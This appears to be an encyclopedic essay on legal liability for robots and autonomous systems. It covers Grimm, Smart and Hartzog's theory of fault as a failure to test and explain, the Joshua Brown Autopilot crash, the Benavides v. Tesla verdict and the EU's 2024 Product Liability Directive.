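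Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, answered Calo in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He doubts that it helps to speak of a technology's "essential qualities", because people keep finding new uses for it. He expects people to treat a robot as a person for some purposes and as an object for others. A family might talk to Rocco every evening and then sell it online. Balkin's view also counts against Smart's claim that robots will always be tools, if Smart means it as a guide to how people will use them.

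Some critics of robot law find that both sides share a deeper assumption. Even when legal scholars avoid the android fallacy, they tend to picture a robot as a distinct physical object, separate from the people who use it or are harmed by it. This picture fits a robot vacuum cleaner much better than software that runs across many devices at once. Hartzog partly avoids the problem. He found Richards and Smart's definition too narrow for consumer protection, so he also discussed software with no body, such as the programs that posed as interested singles on the dating app Tinder.

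Lawyers are still working on these questions. A recent Cambridge handbook on human-robot interaction opens with a warning close to Calo's. According to its *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human-Robot Interaction*, robots that are more like people will pose challenges for contract, criminal, commercial, constitutional and human rights law. Hartzog's article also reappeared as a chapter in the second volume of *Robot Law*, which Calo edited with Michael Froomkin and Kristen Thomasen.

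People still debate whether a robot should ever be a legal person. The warning about the android fallacy is a good argument against granting this status because a robot seems human, but not against granting it for convenience, as the law does with companies. David Vladeck, a law professor whom Grimm, Smart and Hartzog all cite, has raised the possibility of treating driverless cars as legal persons and making them insure themselves. There may be little need for this while the law can require a car's owner or manufacturer to buy the insurance. But a court could order such a car to pay for a crash without anyone believing that it felt remorse.

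## Fault as a failure to test and to explain

Grimm, Smart and Hartzog want courts to judge the people behind an autonomous system by how well they tested it and how clearly they explained its limits. Negligence depends on foreseeable harm, so a company can defend itself by saying that it did not foresee its robot's accident. Their theory, presented at We Robot in 2017 and published in 2021, is meant to solve this problem. Smart and colleagues argue that the company still controlled which tests it ran and what it told other people.

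Grimm, Smart and Hartzog distinguish "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns", and consider only the latter truly unforeseeable. A developer may not know how her robot will behave in snow, but she knows whether she has tested it there, and she can tell her customers.

Under negligence, the victim of an unforeseeable accident gets nothing. This is one reason David Vladeck, the law professor who raised the idea of driverless cars insuring themselves, prefers strict liability when nobody can establish fault. He argues that people injured through no fault of their own deserve compensation, and that a car's makers can spread the cost through its price. He adds that strict liability saves everyone the expense of litigating fault, and that predictable rules may encourage innovation.

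Smart and colleagues find the case for strict liability compelling in some contexts, and they don't say which system is better overall. They offer their theory because courts, lawmakers and industry may prefer a system based on fault. Vladeck's point about expense still applies, since a victim would probably need an expert to go through the company's test records. But even under strict liability, the companies that built a robot may have to divide the cost among themselves, and the theory seems better suited to deciding each company's share.

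### Who owes an explanation to whom

The theory involves three groups. Developers make the basic technology, such as sensors and algorithms. Procurers assemble it into a product for a particular purpose, and end-users use the product. One company can be both developer and procurer. When the two are separate, end-users deal only with procurers, so they learn about a weakness in a sensor only if the developer tells the procurer and the procurer tells them.

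Things can go wrong in four ways. In a syntactic failure, the sensors and software misidentify something. In a semantic failure, someone makes a mistake in translating what people wanted into software. A testing failure occurs when someone skips a necessary test or runs it badly, and a warning failure occurs when someone doesn't properly tell the people who rely on a system about its limits.

Each group has to explain different things. A developer must tell the procurer what the sensors actually detect and how she turned the procurer's instructions into rules and thresholds. If the procurer asks for a robot that finds people in red shirts, for example, the developer should say that it can only find red, person-shaped blobs and will fail under a blue light. The procurer must tell the developer what the robot has to do and under what conditions, such as moonlight or a crowd, and must tell end-users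 where the product is safe to use and which dangers they can reasonably avoid.

Grimm, Smart and Hartzog acknowledge that the four failures overlap. If a camera makes a mistake under a red light because its developer never tested it there, the mistake is a syntactic failure and the missing test is a testing failure. A court that used the categories to divide fault would have to avoid counting the same mistake twice.

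### The security robot

Both joint papers use the example of a robot that patrols a building at night. Grimm and colleagues work through it in detail in the 2018 paper, where the robot must raise an alarm if it finds anyone in a factory except the security guard, who carries a pass. The procurer starts by listing the nouns and verbs that matter, and the developer states what each will mean to the robot.

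| Term | What it means to the robot |
|---|---|
| Person | A person-shaped blob in view of an infrared camera |
| Equipment | An obstacle, other than a wall, that a laser detects at knee height |
| Security pass | A radio tag that the robot can read within ten feet |
| Patrol | Visit every accessible place at a set rate, with little backtracking |
| Confront | Move within three feet of a detected person and ask for a pass |
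| Raise alarm | Send a wireless signal |

The developer also has to disclose known weaknesses, such as the laser's trouble with tall, thin objects and bright daylight. The procurer can promise to keep such objects in containers and to keep out full sunlight, or the developer can add a vertical laser. She then writes a test for each term, which Grimm, Smart and Hartzog loosely call a unit test. The tests don't have to require perfection, so a person detector might pass if its false alarms and misses stay within agreed limits.

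Next, the procurer writes the rules. The robot should always patrol, confront any person it detects, then check for a pass, and raise the alarm if the check fails. These rules have a flaw that is easy to miss, which appears when the robot meets the guard. It detects a person, approaches, asks for a pass and reads a valid tag. Because the guard is still there, the robot detects and confronts him again, and it repeats this for as long as he stays in view.

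This is a semantic failure, because the sensors worked and the software followed its rules exactly. The procurer has to add another verb, "track", so that the robot can recognise someone it has already checked. A human guard would do this without being told. He would also know not to leave the building to question somebody he saw through the window, another example from the 2021 article.

The procurer then states assumptions, for example that the guard patrols once an hour and always turns the lights on. The robot may need further rules for nights when he doesn't. An intruder might crouch to hide, so the person detector needs more tests.

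The last step is to test whole scenarios. In one, the robot must detect 80% of lone intruders who come in, try to steal something and leave. In another, it must raise no more than one false alarm in every *n* patrols.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding that limit can be. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 independent checks for a person on each patrol of an empty factory, and each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly finding one. Suppose every such mistake leads to an alarm, because an object mistaken for a person, such as a coat on a hook, cannot show a pass. The expected number of false alarms per patrol is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. If the procurer will accept only one false alarm per 100 patrols, the error rate has to fall to one in 100,000 checks. A procurer told only that the detector was 99.9% accurate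 might not realise this.

Real checks are not independent, since the same coat may fool the robot every time it passes. The 2018 specification partly deals with this by requiring the robot to see an object from several places before counting it as a detection. That might not help with pictures of people, such as the "long-dead Dutch merchants and their wives" that Smart and colleagues imagine a museum robot spending its nights photographing.

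In the 2021 article, the robot gets its test data by following a human guard for a few nights. The guard presses a button whenever he sees someone the robot should approach. If all the recordings are made on moonless Fridays with few people around, the robot may fail on a Monday under a full moon because moonlight changes the colours in its images, and that would be a testing failure.

Developers can't test everything, so they have to weigh the cost of a test against the harm it might prevent. Courts do something similar in negligence cases when they weigh a foreseeable risk against the burden of guarding against it. But Grimm, Smart and Hartzog leave open which tests matter most, and how to know whether recorded or simulated data represent the place where the robot will work. The 2018 paper relies largely on simulation, which it defends as "better than nothing". By 2021 they conceded that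 they were "just kicking the can down the road" without good answers.

Their partial answer is that developers could share their test sets and add each new failure, much as the standards for cribs and car seats grow when new dangers appear. A developer who skipped a shared test would then have little excuse. The 2018 paper also assumes that the developer is ethical, but a shared set would make it harder for a less scrupulous one to run a thousand easy tests and present them as evidence of good faith.

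### When a warning cannot work

A theory that relies on warnings could give companies a way to blame their customers. Smart and colleagues say that if a company clearly warns people not to use a robot in untested places, fault shifts towards people who use it there anyway. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who presented her work at We Robot in 2016, calls this danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

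Smart and colleagues don't cite Elish, but they have an answer. If a warning cannot work, the procurer must make the product safe whatever the user does, or not release it. Their example is the "handoff" problem, in which a car drives itself but a person must take over in an emergency. People relax when the car is driving. They quote a report that even Ford's engineers, whose job was to monitor self-driving cars, dozed off so often that the company decided to skip that level of automation.

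This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on someone recognising that the warnings don't work. The company usually has the best information about this, but it also has a commercial reason to think its warnings are adequate.

### The crash that killed Joshua Brown

Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla Model S hit a truck turning across the highway while he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Smart and colleagues, relying on a newspaper report, write that he was watching a movie and that the sensor system "thought a truck was a cloud". They use the crash to illustrate all four failures. The syntactic failure was mistaking the truck for a cloud, and the semantic failure was not turning "detect all objects you might run into" into software. The failure to test was not trying the system on back-lit white objects, and the failure to explain was not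 warning that the sensors could fail with the sun in certain positions.

The official investigation does not support the story about the movie or the cloud. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, found no evidence that Brown was using an electronic device, although his phone and one laptop were too damaged to give conclusive results. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), investigators could not determine why he was inattentive. They also found no record that the car had identified the truck, and concluded that the system was not designed to identify crossing traffic.

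NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of a separate inquiry by the federal road safety regulator, gives the technical reasons. The car braked automatically only if its camera and radar agreed. The camera system used a chip from the supplier Mobileye, which classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends that did not include the side of a trailer as a target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car.

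The sensors missed the truck, so there was a syntactic failure, but the semantic failure seems more important. A driver wants a car that avoids collisions, but this system was built mainly to avoid hitting the vehicle in front. A research project sponsored by NHTSA had developed tests for crossing vehicles by 2011, and the braking systems could not reliably respond to them, so the industry had not simply overlooked the test. After Brown's death, NHTSA tried similar tests on a Tesla and a Mercedes, and neither car responded effectively. NHTSA identified no defect, because the Tesla performed as designed and in line with the rest of the industry.

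The limitation was therefore known, and the question under the theory is who had explained it. Mobileye would be the developer, Tesla the procurer and Brown the end-user. Tesla wrote in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads and needed a fully attentive driver. The section on driver assistance contained 16 warnings in ten pages. During Brown's last trip, he received seven warnings from the car to hold the steering wheel. He used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

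The NTSB concluded that Brown either didn't know about the manual's guidance or didn't heed it. The software had let him use Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic, so the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Smart and colleagues' rule about ineffective warnings leads to the same recommendation.

The theory leaves out the truck driver, whose failure to yield comes first in the NTSB's statement of probable cause. He did not build, sell or use the autonomous system, so a court would have to judge him by the ordinary rules of negligence.

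### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2025, a jury considered another Autopilot crash. George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

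McGee settled separately. The jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) lists a claim of defective design under strict liability and a separate claim of failure to warn, so this was not a plain negligence verdict. Reading the case through the four failures is only an exercise, since they were not the basis of the verdict.

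The evidence about warnings fits the theory best. Stempel (2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom let the claim about warnings go to trial partly because owners might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. McGee testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The car had also disabled Autopilot 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash, because he ignored its alerts. He could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

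It is hard to argue that a warning works on a driver who has ignored it that often. On Smart and colleagues' view, Tesla should then have changed the design. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane.

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that it had given extensive warnings. Business groups supported the company in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argued that those features were not industry custom in 2019, that extra automatic braking could cause collisions by stopping for hazards that were not there, and that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. They added that a manufacturer need not warn people of obvious risks. The risk of looking away from the road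 is obvious in an ordinary car, but McGee's testimony suggests that it seemed less obvious to him with Autopilot on.

The division of fault is also relevant to Elish's concern. According to Marquette's commentary, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states if he sued over his own injuries. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's mistakes did not prevent them from recovering. The four failures could help a jury identify what each party did wrong, but not decide what percentage of the fault to assign to each.

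In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is from July 2026.

### Influence and the new European rules

No court seems to have adopted the education theory, and there is little sign that other scholars have developed it. Smart and colleagues had called their article "a provocation" that needed much more work to be useful. By July 2026 it had 278 downloads on SSRN, a website where academics share papers.

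The European Union has chosen strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

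Explanations still matter under these rules, because a court considers the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. But the directive's preamble states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This is close to Smart and colleagues' answer on warnings that cannot work, and it makes it harder for a company to blame the user.

The directive also makes it easier to get evidence. After Brown's crash, investigators had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data. Under the European rules, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The kind of records that Grimm and colleagues want developers to keep could therefore matter even when nobody has to prove fault.

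Foreseeability still plays some role. A company can generally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. The defence resembles Grimm, Smart and Hartzog's exception for unknown unknowns, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company cannot use it just because its own tests were poor.

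The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. National law still governs those claims, and judges have to decide what a careful developer would have tested and explained.
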